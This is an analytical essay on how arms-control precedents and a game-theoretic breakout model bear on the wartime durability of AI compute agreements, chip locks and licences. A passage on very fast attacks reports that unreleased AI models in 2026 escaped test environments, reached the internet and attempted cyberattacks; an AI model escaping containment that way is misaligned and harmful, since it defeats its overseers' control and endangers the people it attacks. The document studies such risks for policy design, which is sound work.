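Engineers can test how long an enclosure resists attack, but they cannot test whether a government at war will let inspectors stay or will give up its stock. No AI agreement has been through a war, so the closest evidence comes from limits on nuclear material, chemical weapons and warships that were in force when a war began or a state decided to rearm.

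These cases are worth studying because war tested them, but that also makes them unrepresentative. Most involve Iraq, Iran, Syria or the Ottoman Empire, which had no nuclear weapons and faced much stronger opponents, so a measure that worked against them might fail against the United States or China.

The sample also leaves out some successes, because historians have little to say about a weapon that left a country years before a war. By 1996, Ukraine had sent Russia the roughly 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and it has fought Russia since 2022 without them. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2004 and sent its last highly enriched uranium abroad in 2009, and it did not regain them during its civil war two years later. Neither country had been close to having a usable arsenal of its own, though, since Moscow held the launch codes for Ukraine's missiles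 and Libya had never got its enrichment plant working.

### Iraq's plan for its inspected fuel, 1990–91

Soon after invading Kuwait on 2 August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to build a nuclear weapon from material that inspectors were watching. The material was the highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to a 1995 IAEA report, General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, started the programme.

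Most of the uranium was in fuel that had already been inside a reactor. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, says this fuel contained 35.58 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the IAEA's 25-kilogram benchmark for one bomb. The fuel was radioactive, so extracting the uranium would have been slow. Iraq's smaller stock of fresh fuel was easier to process.

Iraq planned around the inspectors' timetable. Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that Iraq meant to divert the uranium after a routine inspection in November 1990 and reach the last stage of making the weapon by April 1991. The inspectors found no breach that November, according to an essay in the London Review of Books (1991). Their finding was correct because Iraq had not yet moved the uranium.

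The American-led coalition stopped the programme with a bombing campaign that began on 17 January 1991, five and a half months after the invasion of Kuwait. Iraqi engineers were ready that month to start recovering uranium from the Soviet-supplied fuel, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that without the war, the programme would have produced one or two weapons, in 1991 at the earliest.

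The uranium survived the bombing. At the height of the attacks, Iraqi workers took the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). After the ceasefire, Iraqi staff showed inspectors where it was, and the last of it left the country in 1994. The inspectors did not learn of the crash programme until Kamel defected in August 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

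Inspection neither prevented Iraq from diverting reactor fuel nor revealed its plan to do so. Iraq's enemies were protected because it needed months to turn the fuel into a weapon, and they could bomb it during that time. A data centre offers much less of this protection, because AI chips at an inspected site are already installed and running, whereas reactor fuel needs chemical processing before it can be used in a weapon. Inspections every few months would also be too infrequent, because 100,000 unlocked chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

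Uranium buried in a field keeps its value without upkeep, but chips removed from a data centre under bombardment would be useless until someone found another building with power, cooling and fast connections.

### What inspectors lost sight of in Iran

Iran was under much closer inspection than Iraq had been. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected its facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, and the agency had withdrawn them for their safety by the end of the month. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation only after that, on 2 July.

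The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives the last reliable estimate of Iran's enriched uranium. On 13 June 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60 percent material. The 60 percent material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's benchmark if Iran enriched it further.

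Since then, the agency has had to rely largely on satellite images and inference. One image shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan on 9 June 2025, four days before the war, according to The Korea Herald's *Grossi* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thinks the containers held highly enriched uranium and are probably still there. In The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), he estimated that Isfahan held a little over 200 kilograms, with some more at Natanz, and said nobody had seen signs of a transfer. But the agency had noticed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance in February. Satellite images don't show what vehicles are carrying, and nobody has checked the seals on the containers.

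Attempts to restore access have mostly failed. Under an agreement Grossi reached in Cairo in September 2025, Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged facilities, including a research reactor in Tehran (Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025)). Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding more information. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In June, Washington said Iran would invite the inspectors back (South China Morning Post's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026)), but by mid-November they had seen only the Bushehr power plant.

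International pressure has not changed this. In September 2026, the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Russia and China, two of the council's permanent members, have since joined Iran in saying that full inspections must wait until attacks and threats end (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

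Iran's mission in Vienna also makes a legal argument. Its memorandum, carried by Mehr News Agency's *ايران*, points out that the safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. The IAEA replies that Iran may not suspend the agreement under any circumstances. An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating what inspectors may do during a war, though no clause would have made it safe for inspectors to stay in Iran in June 2025.

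Some of the gaps are older than the war. Inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so they don't know how many centrifuges it has. Iran may have equipment that nobody outside the country has counted, which it could use to rebuild in secret. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the war began, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

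The bombing did much more damage to equipment than to nuclear material. It destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then operating, and in October 2026 Grossi said he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). The uranium may have survived in canisters underground.

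Shipping uranium abroad had worked better, but only for a time. Iran sent roughly 11 tonnes to Russia in 2015 and could not reach it when war came. But Iran kept its centrifuges, and by June 2025 it had built up another stock of almost ten tonnes, some of it far more enriched. It now refuses to send that stock abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. A state may agree to foreign custody in peacetime and reject it once it has been bombed, so the parties to an AI agreement would need to move the chips before a war.

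When bombed, AI chips are again more like the centrifuges than the uranium. They need power and a suitable building, so an attacker has more ways to stop them working. They also wear out, whereas uranium-235 decays too slowly to matter. But a hidden stock of chips can still become more dangerous while inspectors are away. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same chips would achieve about five times as much after 18 months, roughly as long as the IAEA has been unable to track Iran's uranium.

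Model weights are again closer to the uranium, except that a government can copy them as well as hide them.

### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

The war of 2026 also gave the first real evidence of what happens to large commercial data centres under attack. Amazon confirmed that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). The attacks came as Iran retaliated against the UAE for American and Israeli strikes. Reuters called the UAE attack the first known time military action had disrupted a big American technology company's data centre, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

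The trouble began on 1 March, when objects hit one of Amazon's UAE sites and caused sparks and a fire. About 60 Amazon services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones meant to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this backup failed because two zones were lost at once.

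The Nation Thailand reported that both zones were still significantly impaired on 3 March, two days after the first strike. Amazon expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). The disruption probably lasted much longer than those two days, but its full length is unclear. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain operation again later that month, though Amazon did not confirm any direct damage to its buildings (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026)).

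Drones can evidently disable a data centre without levelling it. This supports the claim that compute near a rival would be easy to attack, but it is weaker evidence that an attack would destroy the chips. A fire or a power failure can shut down a building while most of its servers survive. A state at war could move those servers elsewhere, and it could restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. To prevent a 145-day run, an attacker would have to cause damage that lasts for months or attack repeatedly.

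The attacks also weaken the case for hosting chips in a third country. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain had joined the American and Israeli attack on Iran, although both host American forces. A state that kept its chips in such a country could lose the use of them in a war between other states. Amazon's customers could move some of their work to other regions, but under a strict cap there might be no spare chips to move it to.

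### Removing Syria's chemical weapons during a war

Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons during a civil war. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb the government's forces. Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange an alternative. Under a plan agreed on 14 September, Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, declare its stock and let other countries destroy it.

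Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, started with the equipment for making and mixing them, which Syrian workers disabled under their supervision by the end of October 2013. Trucks then took the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where foreign ships collected them. The government missed the 5 February 2014 deadline for removing them and blamed the fighting. The last declared chemicals left on 23 June, and an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised the most dangerous 600 tonnes at sea that summer.

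Disabling the production equipment first meant that Syria could not easily replace the chemicals it was shipping out, unlike Iran, which had kept thousands of centrifuges. Destroying the chemicals in foreign plants also gave lasting protection, because a government that later expels inspectors cannot get the chemicals back.

But the declaration was incomplete. On 4 April 2017, a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin had probably been made with a chemical from its original stockpile. The government had therefore kept some back or continued to make it. After President Bashar al-Assad fled in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have had links to the programme, compared with the roughly two dozen Syria had declared.

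Syria did not have to declare ordinary stocks of chlorine, because people use it to purify water. Government helicopters began dropping chlorine bombs on villages in April 2014, before the last shipment of declared chemicals had left the country. A cap on AI chips would have a similar weakness if it exempted gaming cards or other hardware with everyday uses.

A small hidden remnant is less useful for training a large AI model than for a chemical attack. If Syria had held back 1 percent of its declared chemical stock, it would have had 13 tonnes, far more than it needed for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. A state that held back 1 percent of its 100,000 AI chips would have 1,000, which would need about 40 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

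Moving the chips would also be manageable. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips in their servers would weigh around 1,600 tonnes. That is not much more than Syria's chemicals weighed, and the servers would be far less dangerous to load onto a ship.

The political comparison is much less encouraging. Syria gave up weapons it didn't need to survive, while a superpower threatened to attack and its main ally pressed it to agree. The chemicals had little value to its civilian economy. Chips would be running hospitals and banks as well as military systems, and nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China in the same way.

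### Ottoman battleships in British yards

In the summer of 1914, the two most powerful ships in the Ottoman navy were in Britain. A British company had built *Reşadiye* for the Ottomans, and the Ottomans had bought *Sultan Osman I* from Brazil while it was under construction. The Ottoman government had paid for them partly with donations from the public, and about 500 sailors had travelled to England to take *Sultan Osman I* home.

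Britain seized both ships at the start of August, before it entered the First World War. The Ottoman Empire was still neutral, though it signed a secret alliance with Germany on 2 August. Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, wanted the ships for the British fleet and did not want an enemy to have them. They joined the fleet by September as HMS *Erin* and HMS *Agincourt*, and both fought at the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

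The host could keep the ships because they were in its territory. The Ottomans had paid for them and had a crew waiting, but could not recover them from a country with a much stronger navy. The seizure also gave the host two extra battleships. The main danger of placing compute in a third country is that the host could likewise seize it and use it. Reciprocal siting tries to avoid this by letting the owner destroy the hardware, which the Ottomans could not do with their ships.

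Britain treated Chile, another customer, differently. It bought an unfinished battleship from Chile in September 1914, used it during the war and sold it back in 1920. Chile was neutral and supplied the nitrates that Britain needed for explosives. How a host treats foreign property may depend more on how much it needs the owner's goodwill than on any contract.

The Ottomans soon replaced the seized ships with two German warships, *Goeben* and *Breslau*. These reached the Dardanelles on 10 August, and Germany nominally transferred them to the Ottoman navy six days later. On 29 October they attacked Russian ports under the Ottoman flag, which brought the empire into the war. Historians disagree about how much the British seizure contributed to the Ottoman entry, since the Ottomans had been negotiating with Germany beforehand.

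Replacement computing power could arrive even sooner. Germany had to get its ships across the Mediterranean, past the British navy, while an ally with spare computing power could offer access over a network within hours. An agreement that controlled only each state's own chips would not prevent this. In another respect, chips are easier to protect than battleships, because an owner could lock them from abroad. A host that seized a data centre might find the models encrypted and the chips unable to run without a digital signature.

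### How long rearmament took between the world wars

Germany and Japan both abandoned arms limits in the 1930s. Neither was fighting a world war at the time, so these cases are better evidence about rebuilding than about custody. How long they took depended heavily on what they were rebuilding, as three vessels show.

| Vessel | Construction began | Entered service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *U-1*, a small German submarine | February 1935 | June 1935 | 4½ months |
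| *Bismarck*, a German battleship | July 1936 | August 1940 | 4 years |
| *Yamato*, a Japanese battleship | November 1937 | December 1941 | 4 years |

The Treaty of Versailles had banned German submarines since 1919, but the ban caused almost no delay once Germany decided to ignore it. German engineers had kept working on submarines through a company in the Netherlands, which tested a prototype in Finland, and workers in Kiel had stockpiled parts. Germany launched *U-1* three days before Britain formally agreed to let it have submarines again.

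The Allied commission that checked German disarmament ended its work in January 1927, long before the war and six years before Hitler came to power. By 1927, Germany was already training pilots in the Soviet Union, where there were no inspectors.

The army took longer to rebuild because it lacked trained men. Versailles had limited it to 100,000 soldiers and banned conscription, so most German men born between 1901 and 1913 had no military training. Hitler restored conscription in March 1935, but the army could not train all of these men before it invaded Poland in September 1939. A long ban on large AI training runs might similarly leave engineers short of practice.

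The other powers gained four and a half years between the return of conscription and the war, and used much of that time badly. Britain protested when Hitler announced conscription, but three months later it signed an agreement allowing Germany a fleet 35 percent the size of the British one. The delay would have been worth more if Britain and France had begun to rearm in earnest in 1935.

In December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. It followed the treaty's formal rules while it prepared to leave, so the limits stayed in force for another two years. The battleship *Yamato* entered service seven years after the notice, although designers had started work on it before Japan gave notice. Japan could not shorten the construction much, because even an experienced shipyard needed years to make the armour and guns.

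But Japan started the war without *Yamato*. Nine days before the ship entered service, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor. Two of the carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had begun as a battlecruiser and a battleship. The treaty let Japan convert them instead of scrapping them because carriers then seemed less important. During the 1930s, Japan also built support ships that it could quickly turn into carriers. A limit on training compute could likewise push states towards running existing models on a larger scale.

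How long it takes to make new AI chips depends on whether the chip factories stay open. If they do, new chips take three to six months, about as long as it took to build the submarine *U-1*. If the parties dismantle the factories, rebuilding one takes three to four years even with foreign help, close to the time needed to build the battleship *Bismarck*.

The start of the Second World War made some long projects less attractive. In the summer of 1939, German shipyards began work on two battleships larger than *Bismarck*. The navy stopped both that October, a few weeks into the war, because it needed the steel and workers for submarines, which it could use much sooner.

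## Whether the safeguards steady a crisis or provoke an attack

In a crisis, a government may break an AI agreement because it expects its rival to do so first. A safeguard can ease that fear or make it worse. A lock that restrains an aggressor also restrains its victim, and a data centre within an enemy's reach may tempt the enemy to strike early. Supporters and critics of physical barriers therefore disagree about both how long each design would delay a breakout and whether it would make a government more or less willing to break out or attack.

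### A model of the decision to break out

Aarne and Petrie analyse this decision with a simple model. Two rival states have agreed to limits on AI, and each can either keep to them or secretly break them. When one catches the other cheating, it drops the limits too, and they race until one wins or a catastrophe ruins both. The catastrophe could be an AI system that escapes control, a war between great powers or misuse of AI.

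The model uses four numbers:

- c is the value to a state of continuing to comply, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
- w is the value of winning the race, on the same scale.
- p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.
- q is the chance that whoever breaks the limits first wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race is worth zero, and so is a catastrophe. A state that breaks out first can therefore expect w × (1 − p) × q, and it does better to comply as long as

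w × (1 − p) × q < c.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. A state would then need at least a 74 percent chance of winning for breaking out to make sense. They think inspectors could probably detect a breach quickly enough to make such good odds very unlikely.

The same formula gives the risk of catastrophe needed to deter a state that expects to win. If the first defector wins 75 percent of the time, breaking out is worth 1.125 × (1 − p), where p is the risk of catastrophe, so compliance is better once p passes about 11 percent. Aarne and Petrie's main text gives 10 percent, which is slightly too low for these inputs.

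The other two inputs are guesses. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise between a state that is nearly content with what it has, for which winning is worth little more than 1, and one that always wants more territory and resources, for which it could be worth between 2 and 10. If winning is worth 2, the necessary risk rises from 11 to 33 percent. Aarne and Petrie start their estimate of the risk from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

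They also admit that a state would rather lose to another country than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.2 instead of zero, the 11 percent rises to 15 percent. A more serious problem is that the model treats the risk as fixed. A state with a long lead could slow down and take more care, which would make breaking out safer and more attractive.

### The same model in wartime

Aarne and Petrie do not apply their model to a war in progress. The simplest way to apply it is to lower c, because a state losing a war gains less by complying. The figures below extend their model and keep w at 1.5 and q at 75 percent.

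| Value of continued compliance | Risk of catastrophe needed to deter a breakout |
|---|---|
| 1 (peacetime) | 11 percent |
| 0.8 | 29 percent |
| 0.6 | 47 percent |
| 0.4 | 64 percent |
| 0.2 | 82 percent |

A state that values continued compliance at 0.4 would break out unless it thought the race had at least a 64 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Few governments are likely to think the risk is that high. Fear of AI may therefore be enough to hold an agreement together in peacetime but not to restrain a state that is losing a war.

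A physical safeguard instead has to lower q, the state's chance of winning the race. With the risk at 11 percent and compliance worth 0.4, the state holds back only if q is below 30 percent. A safeguard could lower q that far by slowing the state down, as long as it does not slow the enemy down even more.

The losing side faces most of the pressure to break out. A state that expects to win with conventional weapons might value the existing limits at 1.2. At that value it would not break out first, whatever the risk, but it would still have to worry about its opponent.

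### The fear of moving second

A state that is content to comply may still break out if it expects its rival to do so. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and whoever breaks out first wins 75 percent of the time. Breaking out first is then worth 0.9 and breaking out second 0.3, while mutual compliance is worth 1. Both states would prefer to comply, but if r is the chance that the rival is about to break out, waiting is worth only

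(1 − r) × 1 + r × 0.3.

This falls below 0.9 once r passes 14 percent, so even a state that doesn't want to race would do so on a fairly small suspicion. If the first defector's chance of winning is only 55 percent, r has to reach 74 percent. Reducing the head start therefore makes both sides much less nervous, even if it doesn't lengthen the race.

Crises create many reasons for suspicion. A state might refuse an inspection for an innocent reason or lose track of a shipment of chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that in peacetime the parties could rebuild confidence by denying operating licences to the missing chips, and that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while. Neither remedy is likely to be available after the inspectors have left.

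### When the victim's chips stay locked

Aarne and Petrie therefore think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset-based one, because the victim can respond as soon as it detects a breach. This is unexpected, since chips that only prove compliance seem to make an agreement easier to break.

Suppose states A and B each have 100,000 chips and A has secretly found a software flaw that unlocks all of its own. A can train a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. B does not know about the flaw, so its engineers have to open the enclosures one at a time. At eight hours per chip, with 1,000 crews and half the chips destroyed, B would need about ten months to unlock its chips and train the same model. Even if B started on the same day, it would finish about five months after A.

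Under a verification-based agreement, both sides would need 145 days. If B took a week to notice what A was doing, A would have a week's lead, so A would gain much less by cheating and B would have less reason to worry that A was about to cheat.

The drawback is that a race would be much faster, because neither state has to break any locks and both can start training forbidden models at once. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could be extremely dangerous. In their model, the danger strengthens the agreement, because a higher risk of catastrophe deters defection. But it would not deter a state that was losing badly enough, and the consequences would then be worse than under a ruleset.

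Their conclusion also assumes that A prepared a way to escape the ruleset and B did not. If neither side can escape, the ruleset binds both, and the question of who moves first hardly arises. If both can escape, neither is left bound while the other is free. The worst case is a ruleset that only one side can escape, and B cannot easily find out whether it is the side that is bound.

### An attack that takes only hours

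Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a state that could win, or do catastrophic damage, before anyone could respond. Detecting the breach would not help the victim, so a verification-based agreement would be unstable. If the chips report almost continuously, the state would probably have only hours to act. In April 2025, they did not find such an attack particularly plausible.

It is still hard to see how a state could train a new model and win a war with it in a few hours. Misusing an existing model is a more realistic danger, since 100,000 chips could run about a million copies. If the rules allowed a model to work on defensive cybersecurity but forbade attacks, a state could order all the copies to attack at once and do much of the damage before its rival had read the first alert. Goldstein and Salib mention several incidents in 2026 in which unreleased models escaped from their test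 environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. None came close to a decisive blow against a country, but they make a very fast attack easier to imagine than it was in early 2025.

Limits built into the chips would help against such an attack only if the chips could detect it. A ceiling on training does not restrict the use of finished models.

### Whether exposed data centres invite a first strike

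A state may be tempted to strike an enemy's nuclear weapons first when the strike could destroy the enemy's means of retaliation. A first strike on data centres would usually leave those means intact, because the missiles, aircraft and cyber units that would attack the other side's compute are usually somewhere else. A state that loses its chips can therefore still destroy its attacker's. If both sides can reach each other's data centres, striking first may gain little beyond a few extra days of computing.

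That changes if the attacker can protect its own chips beforehand. A state that plans to attack could move some of its chips out of its declared sites, or wait until it had better air defences. Reciprocal siting makes moving the chips harder, because they are in a foreign country near the rival, and the rival would notice trucks taking them away. But if a fault or a hacker set off the demolition charges during a crisis, the owner could easily mistake the explosion for an attack.

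The relative size of the agreed reserves also matters. A ten-to-one split like Plan A's would tempt the United States to cause a breakdown, while equal reserves would tempt China, which would catch up from well behind. Only reserves in the same ratio as current holdings would give neither side a relative gain, and the parties would have to adjust them every few years.

### Small stocks and hidden chips

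A low cap lengthens any race but increases the advantage of cheating. The table shows how far ahead state A finishes if it has hidden 20,000 chips and both sides begin the larger training run on the same day.

| Declared chips on each side | A finishes in | B finishes in | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 14.2 days | 14.5 days | 7 hours |
| 100,000 | 121 days | 145 days | 24 days |
| 20,000 | 1 year | 2 years | 1 year |
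| None | 2 years | B has to make chips first | Depends on B's factories |

A's hidden chips halve its training time if each side has declared 20,000 chips, but barely shorten it if each has declared a million. A government that suspects its rival of cheating therefore has more to fear under a strict cap. But it also has a year to find and bomb the extra chips. With a million declared chips on each side, it would have 14 days, which might not be enough to do anything.

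After complete scrapping, the outcome depends on whether the chip factories are intact. If they are, B could make new chips and complete the run in five to 17 months at the Chinese production rates estimated for late 2025 and 2026. It would finish before A as long as it noticed the breach within the first seven months. If the parties have dismantled the factories, B would need three to four years just to build one, and A would win unless B could destroy A's hidden site. Dismantling factories delays an honest state that changes its mind longer than any other safeguard, but it also gives the most protection to a state that cheated from the start.

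### Licences as weapons

An operating licence allows a state to disable its rival's chips without firing a missile. Aarne and Petrie suggest that major powers might give each other this ability, though they do not expect anyone to use it often. They describe the arrangement as a less explosive variant of MAIM's threat of sabotage. A state behind in AI could use the threat of disabling chips to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

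Disabling chips kills nobody directly, and the licensor can restore them, which could help in ceasefire talks. These advantages also make a shutdown more tempting than an air strike. A leader who would hesitate to bomb a data centre might withhold a licence signature early in a dispute. If the other side's hospitals and power grid relied on the chips, it might see little difference between a shutdown and a bombing.

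The expiry date also creates a deadline. Suppose a state's chips need a rival's licence but have no training ceiling. With 90 days left on the licence, the rival refuses to renew it. The state can complete 62 percent of a 145-day training run before the chips stop. It has a strong reason to start immediately, and to attack the rival or the locks before the deadline. A one-week licence would limit the state to 5 percent of the run but let the rival shut down the state's economy at a week's notice, and no licence period avoids both problems.

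Countries could also use the power to change the rules against a rival. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a majority could pass new rules, the majority could slow down a type of chip that only one country used. They therefore expect major powers to insist on a veto.

### How China, Nvidia and Congress have reacted

China has already reacted to the possibility of a remote shutdown, although nobody has shown that Nvidia's chips allow one. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the company's H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoors" that would let someone control them remotely.

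Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* goes further, arguing that the company's chips should never have such controls. It says a built-in switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit, in chips that also run medical scanners and air traffic radar. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and the scheme damaged users' trust.

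Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers, and part of its argument concerns secret controls, whereas FlexHEG would have a published design that every party had accepted. But Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure applies to FlexHEG too, because one flaw could remove the limits on every chip or shut every chip down.

American lawmakers have so far concentrated on finding chips rather than disabling them. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop chip smuggling to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not require location-tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill would require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act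 to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports, and a suspicious foreign government could read that as a first step towards remote shutdown.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. The bill would require exported AI chips to have either location tracking or some way to monitor inventories, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The industry had called such tracking "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

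On 30 November, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects data about the chips but doesn't control them, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It runs on the owner's servers, so a government at war could probably order its removal. It would do very little as a wartime safeguard, but it might help inspectors count chips before a war.

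Washington can also restrict access to computing power without putting a switch in any chip. A Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November gives many overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies 90 days to obtain American licences, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and promised to protect Chinese interests. Another bill in the defence package, the Match Act, would require firms such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted chip-making machines, Eastland reports. Because the machines need regular maintenance, withholding permission could gradually stop a factory.

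China's reactions suggest that it would want to inspect every part of a lock. They do not show that Beijing would reject one it had helped to design and could veto, because they concern controls that the United States would hold alone. If Chinese leaders suspect that American chips contain a switch, they have another reason to rely on domestic chips, which no American lock would restrain.

### Combinations that would reduce the danger

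Licences would be safest if they were hard for any one state to use as a weapon. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to agree to disable it. In a war between two of those states, each could license its own chips, so the licences would restrain neither. Restraining them would require a separate training ceiling.

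Another idea is to separate the chips used for AI research from those that run finished models. A rival could veto only the research chips, and the others would fall back on the baseline of permitted computation. A rival's refusal to sign would then stop a research programme without shutting down hospitals, so the owner would have less reason to treat it as an act of war. This depends on chips that can reliably distinguish the two kinds of work.

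The locked victim also needs a way out. One possibility is to give a neutral state a share of the key to the victim's chips, which it would use if inspectors confirmed that the rival had escaped. This would remove much of the benefit of secretly preparing an escape. But using the share would turn the agreement into a race, and each side would try to bribe, deceive or hack the neutral state. Inspectors who had already left might also be unable to confirm an escape.

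Stocks need a similar compromise. A moderate declared stock on each side makes small hidden stocks less decisive, and built-in limits on the declared chips slow an open breakout. In the example, if each side declared 100,000 chips, the benefit of hiding 20,000 more would fall to 24 days. But that benefit would grow again if B's declared chips had built-in limits and A's hidden chips did not. Built-in limits therefore make it more important to count accurately the chips that lack them.

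### Whether a state expecting war would sign

The model also applies to the decision to join. The state that leads in AI has better odds in a race, so it needs a stronger reason to give the race up. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning and still valued winning at 1.5, it would sign if it put the risk of catastrophe above 17 percent. If it also saw a 50 percent chance of a war in which the agreement would still bind it and compliance would be worth only 0.4, the expected value of signing would fall from 1 to 0.7, and the risk needed to justify signing would rise to 42 percent.

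A state that expects war would prefer an agreement that it could leave but its rival could not. Two rivals cannot both have this, but they could still agree if they expected different outcomes. For example, each might believe it would win with conventional weapons and want to keep AI out of the fight.

The country most likely to sign is probably one with powerful armed forces that is falling behind in AI. Aarne and Petrie warn that such a country might otherwise use its military advantage before losing it. A lasting veto over AI development would give it less reason to attack. They expect it to ask for a guarantee that the balance of power will stay roughly the same. The leader would rather keep its lead and promise only not to threaten others' security, for example by leaving their nuclear deterrents intact. The follower could offer concessions to make the leader more willing to accept an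 equal deal, but a leader that expected to fight the follower would probably want very large ones.

A state that had already found a way to unlock its own chips would be glad to sign a ruleset-based agreement just before a war, because the agreement would restrain only its enemy.
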